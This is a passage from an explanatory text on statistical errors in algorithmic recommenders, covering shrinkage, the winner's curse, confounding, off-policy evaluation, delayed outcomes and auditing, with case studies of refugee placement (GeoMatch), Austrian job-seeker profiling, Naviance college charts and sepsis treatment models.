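The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average and pulls harder when there are fewer cases behind it. The software keeps only a fraction *w* of the difference between a region's recorded rate and the average, where

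*w* = *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²/*n*)

Here *t* is the standard deviation of the regions' true job rates, *s*² is the variance of one person's outcome (0.21 in this example), and *n* is the number of past cases. If *t* is 3 percentage points, *w* is about 0.10 with 25 cases and 0.91 with 2,500. A region with a 48% job rate in 25 cases gets an estimate of 31.7%, while a region with a 34% rate in 2,500 cases gets 33.7% and ranks higher. A new region has *n* = 0, so *w* is zero and its estimate is the average.

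When every region has the same number of cases, shrinkage reduces the predicted gain but leaves the regions' order unchanged. With a true spread of 3 points, the best of 26 regions has a real job rate of about 36%. An agency that chooses on 25 cases per region will get about 32% on average, with or without shrinkage, but shrinkage lowers the predicted rate from 49% to that 32%.

The formula needs a value for *t*, which nobody can observe directly. The software can estimate it by comparing how much the recorded rates vary with how much they would vary by chance. In this example, the recorded rates would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points if *t* were 3, and 9.2 points if the regions were identical. With only 26 regions, that difference is far too small to detect, so somebody has to choose *t* on other grounds. Setting it to 9 points instead of 3 changes the estimate for the region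 that recorded 48% to 39%. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian method, which also combines each estimate with prior beliefs about the true values, but Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may have no good source for those beliefs. An auditor who wants to know why a small region is never recommended should probably ask about *t* early on.

### What shrinkage costs people who are unusual

Shrinkage improves estimates on average by treating a small region's unusual record as mostly luck, but sometimes the record reflects a real difference. Suppose a small region has a French-speaking care home that hires many women in their fifties, so their true job rate there is 40%. If the region's 25 past cases show exactly that rate, shrinkage lowers the estimate to 31%, and the woman goes to the large region, where the estimate is 33.7%. The small region would need about 135 past cases at that rate to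 overtake the large one. It may never reach that number if the software keeps sending such women elsewhere, because nobody will then find out how they would have done in the small region.

Machine-learning software usually has a related safeguard built in, known as regularisation. It keeps the estimated effect of each characteristic small unless the data strongly support a larger one. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this safeguard can itself produce false gains. (Winner's curse is another common name for the same effect.)

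In a simplified version of their example, there are two towns, A and B. More schooling improves people's prospects equally in both, and the choice of town makes no difference. Almost everyone in the records went to B, so the records show that schooling helps, but not whether it helps everywhere or only in B. A common type of regularisation attributes half of the effect to schooling in general and half to schooling in B. The model then predicts that a lack of schooling does only half as much harm in A, so it recommends A to everyone with below-average schooling. If one standard deviation of schooling is worth 10 points of employment, the average predicted gain from placing people this way is 2 points, but the true gain is zero. Checking the model's predictions against past cases would hardly reveal the error, because nearly all of them are in B.

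Bastani and colleagues also ran a test with realistic amounts of data. They simulated 33,000 past refugees and 43 places, modelled on the American setting. Some people had better prospects than others and some places were better than others, but no kind of person did especially well in any particular place. Since every place had to be filled, no arrangement could raise total employment. They then applied the type of software that an earlier research team had proposed for real refugees. It estimated that its placements would raise employment by around 60%. Two other methods gave smaller estimated gains, which were also false. The models passed the usual tests of accuracy. There were nearly 770 past cases per place on average, but far fewer for, say, people from a rare country of origin in a small town. The software could choose the combinations for which the model's predictions were too high.

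Published estimates of the gains from real refugee-matching tools had ranged from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that such estimates could look just as good even if the tools failed, though Bastani and colleagues make clear that it does not show that they do fail. Before publishing, they sent their criticism to the researchers behind the tools. One team responded with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), which estimates the gains without relying on the model's own predictions. A randomized trial is a stronger test still, and the Swiss trial reported in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) found an improvement.

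### Borrowing from similar places

A small region has too few past cases for reliable predictions, and the national average may be wrong for it. The method that Jain and colleagues developed for placing asylum seekers in Switzerland's 26 cantons is a compromise between using regional and national data. Their data covered people assigned between 2018 and 2022, with 50 to 3,900 past cases per canton. The outcome was whether a person found any work within two years.

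The method starts with one model trained on the whole country. For each past case, the software subtracts the model's prediction from what happened. It then trains a second, smaller model on these differences to learn how each canton departs from the national pattern. The final prediction is the national one plus the canton's correction. In the simpler version, each correction uses only the canton's own cases. In the full version, the software looks for other cantons whose corrections also help predict this canton's outcomes, and pools their cases. It considers up to ten cantons and keeps the group small unless a larger one is clearly better. If no other canton helps, it uses only the canton's own cases.

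Pooling adds cases but also brings in places where people fare differently. For two places with *n* and *m* past cases, the researchers' formula for the expected error in a simplified model reduces to a short rule. The first place benefits from borrowing if

*d* < 1/*n* + 1/*m*

where *d* measures how much conditions in the two places differ. A canton with 50 cases can borrow from one with 950 as long as *d* is below 0.021. For a canton with 3,900 cases, the limit is 0.0013, about a sixteenth of that. Small places can therefore gain from fairly dissimilar neighbours, while large ones need a close match.

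Jain and colleagues compared methods by selecting, for each canton, the 20% of people with the highest predicted chance of employment there. They then measured the employment rate among those whom officials had actually sent to that canton. Officials had assigned people more or less at random, so this rate indicates how useful the predictions would be for placement. The results below use random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.

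| Method | Found work, among top-ranked people | Prediction error in the smallest third of cantons |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each canton | 37.5% | 0.102 |
| One national model | 39.4% | 0.095 |
| National model plus canton's own correction | 40.0% | 0.094 |
| National model plus correction from pooled cantons | 40.1% | 0.094 |

Separate models for each canton did worst, as expected given how few cases some cantons had. The corrections improved the national model slightly. Searching for similar cantons added only another 0.1 points, well below the standard error of about 0.4 points. The search helped more in an artificial dataset where researchers had deliberately made some places alike. For the Swiss authorities, the corrected national model without the search looks about as good and is easier to explain.

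Explanation matters here because the groupings can be hard to understand. The software used cases from Bern in its predictions for Uri, and cases from French-speaking Vaud in its predictions for Italian-speaking Ticino. Jain and colleagues warn against assuming that grouped places are alike in any ordinary sense. A placement officer who knows Ticino well would have trouble judging whether cases from Vaud should be used in predictions for Ticino.

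### Colleges without a chart

Designers can also withhold unreliable estimates. Naviance, an American college-planning platform, gives pupils a chart for each college showing the grades, test scores and admission results of earlier applicants from their own high school. It displays a college's chart only if enough pupils from that school have applied there. According to EdSurge (2019), the minimum is five past applicants, though schools can set it anywhere from one to ten.

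Christine Mulhern used this minimum to measure the charts' effect in her Harvard dissertation, *Personalized Information and College Choices* (2020). She used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A college with five past applicants from a school is about as popular there as a college with four, but only the first has a chart. If later pupils apply noticeably more often to the first, the chart is the likely reason. EdSurge reports that pupils in the district she studied were about 20% more likely to apply to a college when they could see its data. In *Changing College Choices with Personalized Admissions Information at Scale* (2021), Mulhern found that the charts changed where pupils applied and enrolled, and that pupils responded most when a chart suggested a good chance of admission. More than 40% of American high-school pupils have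 access to the platform.

A pupil's choices therefore depend partly on where older pupils at her school happened to apply. If nobody from her school has applied to a college, it has no chart, even if it would suit her. Without a chart, the college attracts fewer applicants from the school and may stay below the minimum for years.

The minimum does not guarantee much accuracy either. If a college admits half of the applicants with a certain record, the standard error of the admission rate among five of them is 22 percentage points. Each chart also has lines marking the average grades and scores of admitted pupils, and with five applicants those could be the averages of two or three people. Even with plenty of data, a pupil can easily mistake the lines for entry requirements, though about half of admitted pupils fall below them, according to Mulhern's conference paper *How Student Misinterpretation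 of College Admissions Data Reduces College Aspirations*.

The charts appear to help some pupils and discourage others. Inside Higher Ed reports that Black, Latino and poorer pupils were among those who benefited most in Mulhern's study. In a separate study of 17,000 high-achieving pupils, described by The Hechinger Report, 24% applied to the most competitive colleges before their schools bought Naviance, but only 16% in the years just after. The lead author, Sabina Tomkins, was not sure exactly why. A school that lowers the minimum to one will show its pupils more colleges, but on weaker evidence. A counsellor can widen the choice without that drawback by suggesting colleges that have no chart.

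### Job seekers with gaps in their records

In November 2018, the Austrian public employment service (AMS) began testing software that predicted job seekers' prospects and recommended how much help each person should get. The AMS planned to use it nationwide from 2020. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) reconstructs how the software worked from official documents. People with more than a 66% chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months went into group A. Those with less than a 25% chance of at least six months' work in the next two years went into group C. Everyone else went into group B. The AMS intended to spend most of its training money on group B because it believed that expensive programmes made little difference to the other two groups.

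The predictions relied heavily on a person's work record over the previous four years, which many people did not have. The developers therefore built separate models for four populations: people with complete records, people with fragmented ones, people with a "migration background", and young adults. Each population had a model for both time horizons at each of 12 points in a spell of unemployment, which made 96 models in all. Separate models keep the patterns of people with long Austrian careers from distorting predictions for recent immigrants. But each model is trained on fewer cases, and the Swiss results suggest that this can reduce accuracy overall. The AMS did not publish its reasons for dividing people into these groups.

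Fixed cut-offs make errors from small samples more harmful. Consider a man whose true chance of finding work within two years is 30%, which should put him in group B. If his estimate came from 100 similar people, its standard error would be 4.6 points, and about one time in seven the estimate would fall below the 25% cut-off and put him in group C. With 1,000 similar people, that would happen less than once in a thousand.

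The published accuracy figures do not show whether having too few similar cases caused errors in practice. The developers reported that between 80% and 91% of classifications were correct for a selection of models and groups. They gave a figure for people with a migration background six months into their unemployment, but none for the start, when the service had the least information about them. Even an auditor with full access would have found it difficult to measure accuracy for the smallest groups, because estimates based on few cases are imprecise.

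Broad categories also caused problems for people who were unlike the rest of their group. The one model the developers published in detail lowered a person's score for being a woman. Allhutter and colleagues point out that employers in some sectors prefer women, so a woman looking for work there could lose points for something that was an advantage. The model also reduced occupations to two types, production and services.

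The AMS told Austria's equal-treatment ombud that it had set the cut-offs so that errors and doubtful cases would tend to end up in group B, where people got the most support. The developers' paper describes a different method, choosing the cut-offs for statistical accuracy, so it is unclear how far the AMS followed the approach it described to the ombud. The AMS also promised full support to people under 25 whatever their score. That protected one of the groups with thin records, but immigrants over 25 had no such guarantee, and the AMS acknowledged that a high proportion of refugees ended up in group C.

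## Errors that come from missing and late outcomes

More past cases reduce chance errors, but some errors stay the same size however many records a service has. A refugee whom officials sent to Bern has a work record there but none in Ticino. How she would have fared in Ticino is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to a person under an option they did not take. Because a service has only one outcome per person, it has to compare options across different people, and the comparison is fair only if those people were alike to begin with.

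### A course that makes no difference

Suppose an employment service is deciding whether to recommend a bookkeeping course. It has records on 1,000 job seekers, of whom 400 are highly motivated and 600 are less so. The highly motivated have a 60% chance of finding work within a year, the others have a 30% chance, and the course doesn't change either figure. But the job seekers chose whether to enrol, and most who enrolled were highly motivated.

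| | Took the course | Of these, found work | Did not take it | Of these, found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 300 | 180 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Less motivated | 100 | 30 (30%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 210 (52.5%) | 600 | 210 (35%) |

If the records don't include motivation, the service has only the bottom row, where the course seems to raise employment by 17.5 percentage points. The course does not actually raise employment. The gap is due to confounding, which means that something that influenced people's choice also influenced their outcome. Having 100,000 records instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin of error on the gap from about six points either way to 0.6, which would make the service more confident in the wrong conclusion.

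If caseworkers had recorded motivation, the service could have compared people within each row and found no difference. In practice it might have a rough substitute, such as missed appointments, which would remove only part of the error. Confounding can also make a useful option look harmful. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The sickest patients may get fluids earlier and still do worse, so early fluids can look dangerous.

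How people made the old decisions therefore matters a great deal. Officials placed many refugees without considering where they would find work, so those records resemble data from an experiment. Doctors, however, choose a treatment based on the patient's condition, and they don't record everything they notice at the bedside.

Sometimes a person's outcome is missing because they left hospital or stopped reporting to the service. If people who are doing badly are more likely to disappear, the remaining records make outcomes look better than they are. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) proposes estimating each patient's chance of dropping out and giving more weight to similar patients who stayed. The estimate is hard to check because that would require the missing outcomes.

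### Testing a new rule on old decisions

Suppose officials want to send French speakers to Town A and everyone else to Town B. Before adopting this rule, they can look for past arrivals who happened to go where it would have sent them. Their records cover 500 French speakers and 500 others, and one in ten people were assigned to Town A at random, with the rest going to Town B. Fifty French speakers went to Town A, and 20 of them found work. Of the 500 others, 450 went to Town B, and 135 of those 450 found work.

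Altogether, 155 of these 500 people found work, or 31%. That figure is misleading because French speakers make up half of all arrivals but only a tenth of the people whose placement matched the rule. The officials can correct it by weighting each person by one divided by the probability of the placement they received. Each French speaker in Town A then counts as 10 people, and each of the others in Town B as 1.11. The estimate becomes

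(20 × 10 + 135 × 1.11) / (50 × 10 + 450 × 1.11) = 350/1,000 = 35%

This method is called inverse probability weighting, or importance sampling. It uses only real outcomes, so nobody has to predict the counterfactual ones. According to Bastani and colleagues, it gives the right answer on average if officials know the placement probabilities and developed the rule on different data.

The drawback is that a few people can end up with most of the weight. The effective sample size measures how serious this is:

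effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size in the example is 180, so the 500 matching records are about as informative as 180 equally weighted ones. If chance had sent only one person in a hundred to Town A, there would be five French speakers there, each with a weight of 100. The effective sample size would fall to 20, although 500 records would still match. One more job among those five people would raise the estimate by ten points. If no French speaker had ever gone to Town A, reweighting could not estimate the rule's effect on them.

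Medical treatment makes this harder because doctors make repeated decisions for each patient. Suppose a doctor and a system agree 70% of the time, and there are 12 decisions over two days. If each agreement is independent, they agree on all 12 for only 1.4% of patients, which would be 53 patients in a group of 3,855. Gottesman and colleagues studied a group of that size and found that the effective sample size for one sepsis treatment policy was a few dozen. They conclude that such records are better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatments. An auditor can ask for the effective sample size without understanding the rest of the software. Some researchers now publish it, as in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026).

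### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over this kind of evidence began in 2018, when *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented a system that recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The team used reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of decisions with the best result. Every four hours, the software assigned a patient to one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses. Survival for 90 days counted as +100 and death as −100. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the system analysed the records of 96,000 American patients.

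The researchers reported that the system's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' choices, and that mortality was lowest among patients who received the doses the system would have recommended. The second finding could have the same flaw as the bookkeeping course example. A doctor may give an unusual dose because a patient is already getting worse, in which case the patient's decline explains both the mismatch with the system's recommendation and the higher risk of death.

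Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed another problem with the estimated values in one of the original paper's charts. The chart compared policies over 500 runs, and in most of them, giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 patients are stable, get no drugs, and have a 90% survival rate. The other 200 are critically ill. Doctors treat all of them, and half survive, so overall survival is 82%. If a rule of never giving drugs is evaluated only on patients whose treatment matches it, only the 800 stable patients count, and the rule's estimated survival rate is 90%. The rule appears to beat the doctors by eight percentage points, but the records include no untreated critically ill patients. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling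 with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same danger in sepsis data and omits this kind of evaluation because of it.

Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the method using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. In a case they published, their version recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. They did not have the original code and used one-hour periods instead of four-hour ones, so this is better evidence about the method than about the AI Clinician itself. The original team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that there was no sign of the system favouring less sick patients. But they agreed that where the system and the doctors differ, the records support few conclusions about either.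 This is a large concession, because advice can only help a patient when it differs from what the doctor would have done.

Later work on sepsis identifies two other problems. Treatments often given to very ill patients have poor recorded results because the patients are so ill, while a rare treatment may have a high estimate based on a few lucky cases. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that a system could learn to recommend dangerous treatments this way. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that the usual comparison between doctors and a system treats doctors as picking treatments at random, in the proportions seen among patients with similar records. Doctors who know more than the database could therefore get better results than the system even when their estimated value is lower.

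### Newer evidence on sepsis

More recently, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower question, which leaves fewer ways for doctors and software to disagree. They developed a rule for when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors had acted as the rule recommended (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

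The researchers adjusted for many recorded differences between patients and ran checks for confounding. One check used an outcome that vasopressin should not affect, namely whether deaths fell in odd- or even-numbered time periods. But the rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, far more than the 31% who received it from doctors. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, so they do not refute it, but they are a good reason to test it in a trial before changing the treatment of more than half of patients.

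A system can also score well on average while giving poor advice for difficult patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated another system by reweighting the records of 6,928 patients. On their scale, which combines survival with changes in the severity of illness, the system's recommendations scored 2.97 points above the doctors' decisions overall. For patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, the recommendations scored 2.98 points below the doctors' decisions. The second figure is too uncertain to show that the doctors were better, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant.

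The researchers then chose six complex cases and asked a panel of five sepsis experts to rate every possible treatment. Always following the system would have led to an optimal choice 31.8% of the time, while physicians working without it chose optimally 47.1% of the time. Although these ratings are expert judgments rather than patient outcomes, they cover treatments that no doctor gave, for which the records contain no outcomes.

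The AI Clinician has meanwhile moved into hospital testing. In the first study, described in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, investigators showed its recommendations to off-duty clinicians. The next study put it at the bedside in four British intensive care units. Testing with off-duty staff can reveal dangerous recommendations without putting anyone at risk, but it cannot show whether patients would have done better on the recommended doses, since nobody received them on the system's advice.

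### How much refugee placement could gain

Refugee placement suits this kind of evidence better than sepsis does, because each family gets one placement and officials made many placements more or less at random. In 2018, the developers of the placement software GeoMatch published a backtest, which estimates how past cases would have turned out under a new rule. Their research group, the Immigration Policy Lab, summarises the result as a 40% to 70% increase in employment in the United States and Switzerland. The predicted employment rate rose from 34% to 47% in the United States and from 15% to 26% in Switzerland.

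The researchers filled in the missing outcomes with the software's own predictions. If the software moved someone from Bern to Geneva, the backtest counted that person's predicted chance of work in Geneva as the outcome. The same method produced false gains in Bastani and colleagues' simulation.

*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, by members of the original team and others, re-examines the American figures using reweighting and a combined method. The combined method starts with the software's predictions for the recommended places, then corrects them using the reweighted prediction errors for people who really went to those places. In large samples, this works if either the placement probabilities or the predictions are right.

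The researchers also varied the data (the original set or all placements from 2016), the timing of placements (all at once or as people arrived), and the source of placement probabilities (simple counts or estimates based on people's characteristics). In some versions, they pooled all places that received under 1% of refugees. The table shows selected results in percentage points, compared with actual employment of about 34%.

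| Data and method | Gain predicted by the software | Gain from reweighting | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, simple counts | 13.2 | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Original data, estimated probabilities, small places pooled | 12.5 | 20.7 | 10.6 to 30.9 |
| 2016 data, everyone at once, simple counts | 8.4 | 4.3 | −7.0 to 15.7 |
| Same, small places pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 | −7.7 to 10.9 |
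| 2016 data, as people arrived, simple counts, small places pooled | 6.5 | 10.3 | 0.3 to 20.3 |

All 30 estimates, from ten set-ups and three methods, are positive. They range from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six of the confidence intervals include zero and a seventh has zero as its lower limit. The researchers conclude that the original estimate was not inflated. The results support this to some extent, since the software's own figure was lower than the reweighted one in six of the ten set-ups. However, the 30 estimates come from two overlapping groups of refugees, so they are far from independent. An agency could reasonably conclude that the software probably helps, but it could not count on a gain of a particular size.

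The estimates vary so much because there are dozens of destinations, and each person who went to one of the smallest is counted as more than a hundred people. Bastani and colleagues describe this as a typical problem with medium-sized datasets, which have enough records to train a model that looks accurate but too few to check the predicted gains without relying on the model's own predictions.

The Swiss backtest predicted a gain of 11 points, and the later trial measured 4.6 points in the 36th month after placement, but the two figures are not directly comparable. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* lists several differences. The backtest placed a whole year's arrivals at once and could group people of the same origin in the cantons that suited them. In the trial, the software had to place families as they arrived and keep each origin group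 spread across the cantons. It also had less information about each person.

Comparing percentage increases is even more misleading, because employment without the software was 15% in the backtest and 45% in the trial. The increase was 73% in the backtest and about 10% in the trial, but the backtest's gain of 11 points would have been an increase of only 24% from the trial's 45%. The trial still fell short of the backtest, but by much less than the percentages suggest.

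### Waiting three years for a result

GeoMatch's objective in Switzerland was the share of months a person was employed in the three years after placement. When officials placed a family in January 2022, the newest complete results were for people placed in January 2019. Staff retrained the software about once a quarter, which added new records but did not shorten the three-year delay. If the job market changes in the meantime, the software may keep making the same mistake for years before it appears in the results. Human checkers who rely on the same outcomes have to wait just as long.

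A proxy, an early result used in place of a later one, would shorten the wait. The 90-day employment measure in American refugee placement gives results about 12 times as fast as a three-year measure, but it can rank places in the wrong order. Suppose Town X has plenty of temporary warehouse work, while Town Y starts people on a language course. After 90 days, 40% have jobs in X and 15% in Y, but after three years the figures are 30% in X and 45% in Y. Software that uses the 90-day figure will send people to X.

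The usual check on a proxy might not catch this error. In both towns, people who find work early may be more likely to have work three years later, so the early result seems to predict the later one. But the service needs to know whether the proxy ranks the towns in the same order as the final outcome does, and it can find out by following some people from each town for the full three years.

In the Swiss trial, employment in the two groups was nearly the same throughout the first year, and the gap appeared later. An official who judged the software on first-year employment would probably have abandoned it.

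Sepsis researchers face the same choice on a timescale of hours and days. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a system rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target may cause lasting harm by giving excessive doses of vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician cannot learn how these drugs affect blood pressure because it counts only survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues combined hospital deaths with blood pressure, organ function and other short-term measures. This gives the software faster feedback, but someone still has to decide how much each measure counts.

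### When recommendations create the data

Once people start following a system's recommendations, those recommendations determine which outcomes it can learn from. Suppose that for people with a certain background, the true chance of finding work is 35% in Town A and 45% in Town B. Town A has a long record that shows 35%. Only ten such people have gone to Town B, and two found work. A result that low would happen by chance about one time in ten. The software then sends everyone like them to A. New records keep A's estimate near 35%, while B's stays at 20% because nobody goes there. Shrinkage would raise B's estimate somewhat, but would not add any new cases.

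If the first ten people in B had been unusually lucky instead, the software would have sent more people there, and their results would soon have lowered the estimate. New results therefore tend to correct overestimates, but an underestimate can last indefinitely. Caseworkers are unlikely to notice an underestimate, because the people who would have done better in B are all in A, doing about as well as predicted.

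Feedback also makes it harder to evaluate a replacement algorithm. Reweighting requires past cases in which similar people went to different places. Swiss placement officers followed 97% of the recommendations they saw. If they followed GeoMatch that closely for every family, there would soon be few recent records of people in places it did not recommend, and the effective sample size for evaluating any very different rule would be tiny.

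An agency can prevent this by continuing to place some people at random, as the Swiss trial did with its control group. An agency that places 5,000 people a year and assigns 5% of them at random across 26 regions gets about ten such cases per region a year. That is enough to detect a large error after several years, but not enough to learn much about small groups. The 250 people placed at random each year may miss out on a better place.

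Overrides also send people to places the software did not recommend, but they are a poor substitute for random placement. An officer might send a nurse to Ticino because a clinic there has already offered her a job. The database then records that a nurse found work in Ticino. Unless the officer also records the job offer, the next version of the software will count her success as evidence that Ticino is a good place for nurses.

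## Auditing a recommender

Auditors can detect faults that no caseworker would notice from her own cases, but only if they have the right material. They can find a badly chosen objective in the design documents before the system has recommended anything. An ordinary user account lets them test whether the system treats men and women alike. They need several years of outcomes to check whether people did as well as the system predicted, and monthly records of its recommendations to see when those recommendations change.

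An audit also needs a precise question. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes a method for social media platforms that would also suit other recommenders. The auditors first study the platform and decide whom to involve, including people it affects. They then turn each general worry into a scenario that names who is harmed, how, by which part of the system, and with what further consequences. They choose a measurement only after that, and report it in enough detail for others to repeat. At an employment service, "the system is unfair to parents" might become "single parents see fewer jobs within school hours than other people with the same qualifications, and stay unemployed longer", which an auditor can measure. Meßmer and Degeling warn that without such a structure, companies may use audits mainly to legitimise what they already do.

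### The Dutch GeoMatch on paper

Reviewing documents requires no access to the software, and outsiders often have no other option. One such review produced a detailed critique of the Dutch version of GeoMatch, a refugee placement tool also used in Switzerland. The Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) began the project in 2021 with GeoMatch's developers, the Immigration Policy Lab. The software recommends one of 35 labour-market regions for people who have received a residence permit. COA aimed to raise employment in the first year by four percentage points, or one-third, which implies a starting rate of about 12%.

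In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) analysed 35 documents that they and journalists from Follow the Money obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They concentrated on COA's project plan, the developers' 104-page technical description and a 49-page audit by the consultancy Deloitte. COA took almost nine months to decide on one request from November 2023, and withheld part of the material (*besluit inzake uw verzoek op grond van de Wet open overheid*, 2024). Despite several requests, the researchers never received the final list of predictors and had to piece it together from other documents.

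The technical description defines success as any employment during the 12 months after a person moves into housing, so someone who works for a single day counts as much as someone who works all year. Alajak and colleagues contrast this definition with a Dutch official statistic that requires at least 12 hours of work a week for six months. COA's entry in the government's public algorithm register, *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), lists taxable income as a second target, which would capture some of the difference between a day's work and a year's. An auditor would need to find out whether income affects the recommendations officers see.

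GeoMatch scores each region by the chance that at least one member of the family finds work there. Suppose a man has a 40% chance in Region X and his wife has 5%, while in Region Y he has 30% and she has 18%. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds work is

1 − (0.60 × 0.95) = 43.0% in X

1 − (0.70 × 0.82) = 42.6% in Y

The software ranks X above Y, although the couple's expected number of jobs is higher in Y (0.48 against 0.45) and her chance of finding work there is more than three times as high. The rule counts her prospects, but a second earner adds less to the score when the first is likely to find work. An agency that wanted both partners to work would need a different rule, such as maximizing the expected number of jobs.

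The developers also left out of the data anyone who had moved on to a second or third region, because they could not tell which region to credit for a later job. About 20% of refugees in the Netherlands relocate, so this could exclude many people. In a hypothetical example, officials place 100 people in each of two regions. In Region A, 20 people fail to find work and leave, and 40 of the remaining 80 find jobs. In Region B, five people fail to find work and leave, and 43 of the remaining 95 find jobs. Counting only those who stayed makes Region A look better, at 50% against 45%, even though Region B has the higher rate among everyone placed, at 43% against 40%.

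Alajak and colleagues conclude that the software learns to send refugees where they are likely to stay rather than where they would succeed, but a model cannot learn where people stay if its data exclude everyone who leaves. In this example, it would favour the region that more people left. The error could run the other way if people left for better jobs elsewhere. COA could avoid the problem by keeping movers in the data and recording their results under their first region, since the first placement is the decision the software is supposed to improve.

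COA's project plan describes matching refugees' skills and preferences with regional labour needs, but the databases behind GeoMatch contain nothing about vacancies or shortages in the 35 regions. The software uses only data on how earlier refugees fared. If a large employer opens in a region this spring, GeoMatch's recommendations will not reflect it until refugees have found work there and their results have reached the database.

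### What Deloitte left out

Deloitte audited the technical and ethical aspects of GeoMatch during its development and found that the model was "fed more than it needs", meaning that it had too many predictors. The developers had deliberately included every predictor with a plausible link to employment because, they argued, their machine-learning method selects the useful ones and is robust to the rest. This defence is reasonable when there are many cases, but when a region has few, each extra predictor makes the model more likely to pick up a pattern that arose by chance.

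According to Alajak and colleagues, Deloitte also noted in its report that the review had excluded key safeguards, so it remained uncertain whether the system fully complied with data-protection law and whether personal data could leak outside the EU. Someone who heard only that Deloitte had audited the system could assume that the audit had settled both points. The first thing to look for in any audit report is therefore its scope.

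A different consultancy, Berenschot, assessed the risks to privacy and the risks from using AI. It warned that country of birth and language could act as proxies for ethnicity or religion, which the model did not use directly. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* quotes a similar warning of a "high risk of discrimination" from one of the reports. COA went ahead with the pilot. The auditors had identified a risk, which does not establish that anyone received a worse placement, and neither consultancy could stop the project.

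### Reading a variable-importance plot

The strongest accusation against the Dutch system, GeoMatch, is that it matches refugees by who they are rather than what they can do. The evidence comes from 35 variable-importance plots, one for each region, which the developers published in an appendix to the technical description. Each plot has a bar for every predictor, whose length shows that predictor's share of the total influence on the model's predictions. GeoMatch makes these predictions using gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

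Alajak and colleagues compared the plots and found that age at placement and the month and year of placement consistently had the most influence. Country of origin, language, sex and marital status also ranked highly, while work experience in particular industries ranked low. Even in Twente, which has a technical university, and in the technology hub around Eindhoven, experience in automation and IT had less than a fifth of the influence of factors such as age or marital status. The researchers conclude that GeoMatch does not match people by skills in any meaningful way, and that its reliance on protected traits creates a risk of discrimination.

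The plots are weak evidence for this. A bar measures how much a predictor helps to guess who will find work within one region, whereas a placement depends on how a person's chances differ between regions. Suppose younger refugees have a 40% chance of work in Region X and 35% in Region Y, while older ones have 20% and 15%. Age would have a long bar in both regions. But the chance of work is five points higher in Region X for both groups, so age would not affect whom the software sends there, even if places are limited.

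Suppose that IT experience adds ten points in Y and nothing in X, and that one refugee in 50 has it. Its bar would be very short because it makes no difference to the other 49, yet it would determine where the fiftieth should live. The month and year of placement probably have long bars because the job market changes over time. But everyone COA places in the same month has the same values, so these predictors affect the choice of region only if the job market has changed more in some regions than in others.

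The length of a bar also depends on how the developers recorded the data. They divided work experience into more than ten yes-or-no predictors, one for each industry, which spreads its influence over many short bars. They divided country of origin and language in a similar way, so the plots understate their influence too. Age is a single predictor with many possible values, which gives a decision tree more places to split and tends to lengthen the bar.

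The bars also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Alajak and colleagues point out that "male" has a long bar and "female" has none, and infer that the model has learned a strong positive link between being male and finding work. That link is plausible, but the bar would be just as long if being male lowered the prediction. "Female" has no bar because a yes-or-no predictor for "male" already covers both sexes.

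None of this shows that GeoMatch doesn't discriminate. A model can also discriminate through a predictor with low measured importance, or without using the trait itself as a predictor. If mother tongue carries nearly the same information as ethnicity, the software can sort people by ethnicity without recording it.

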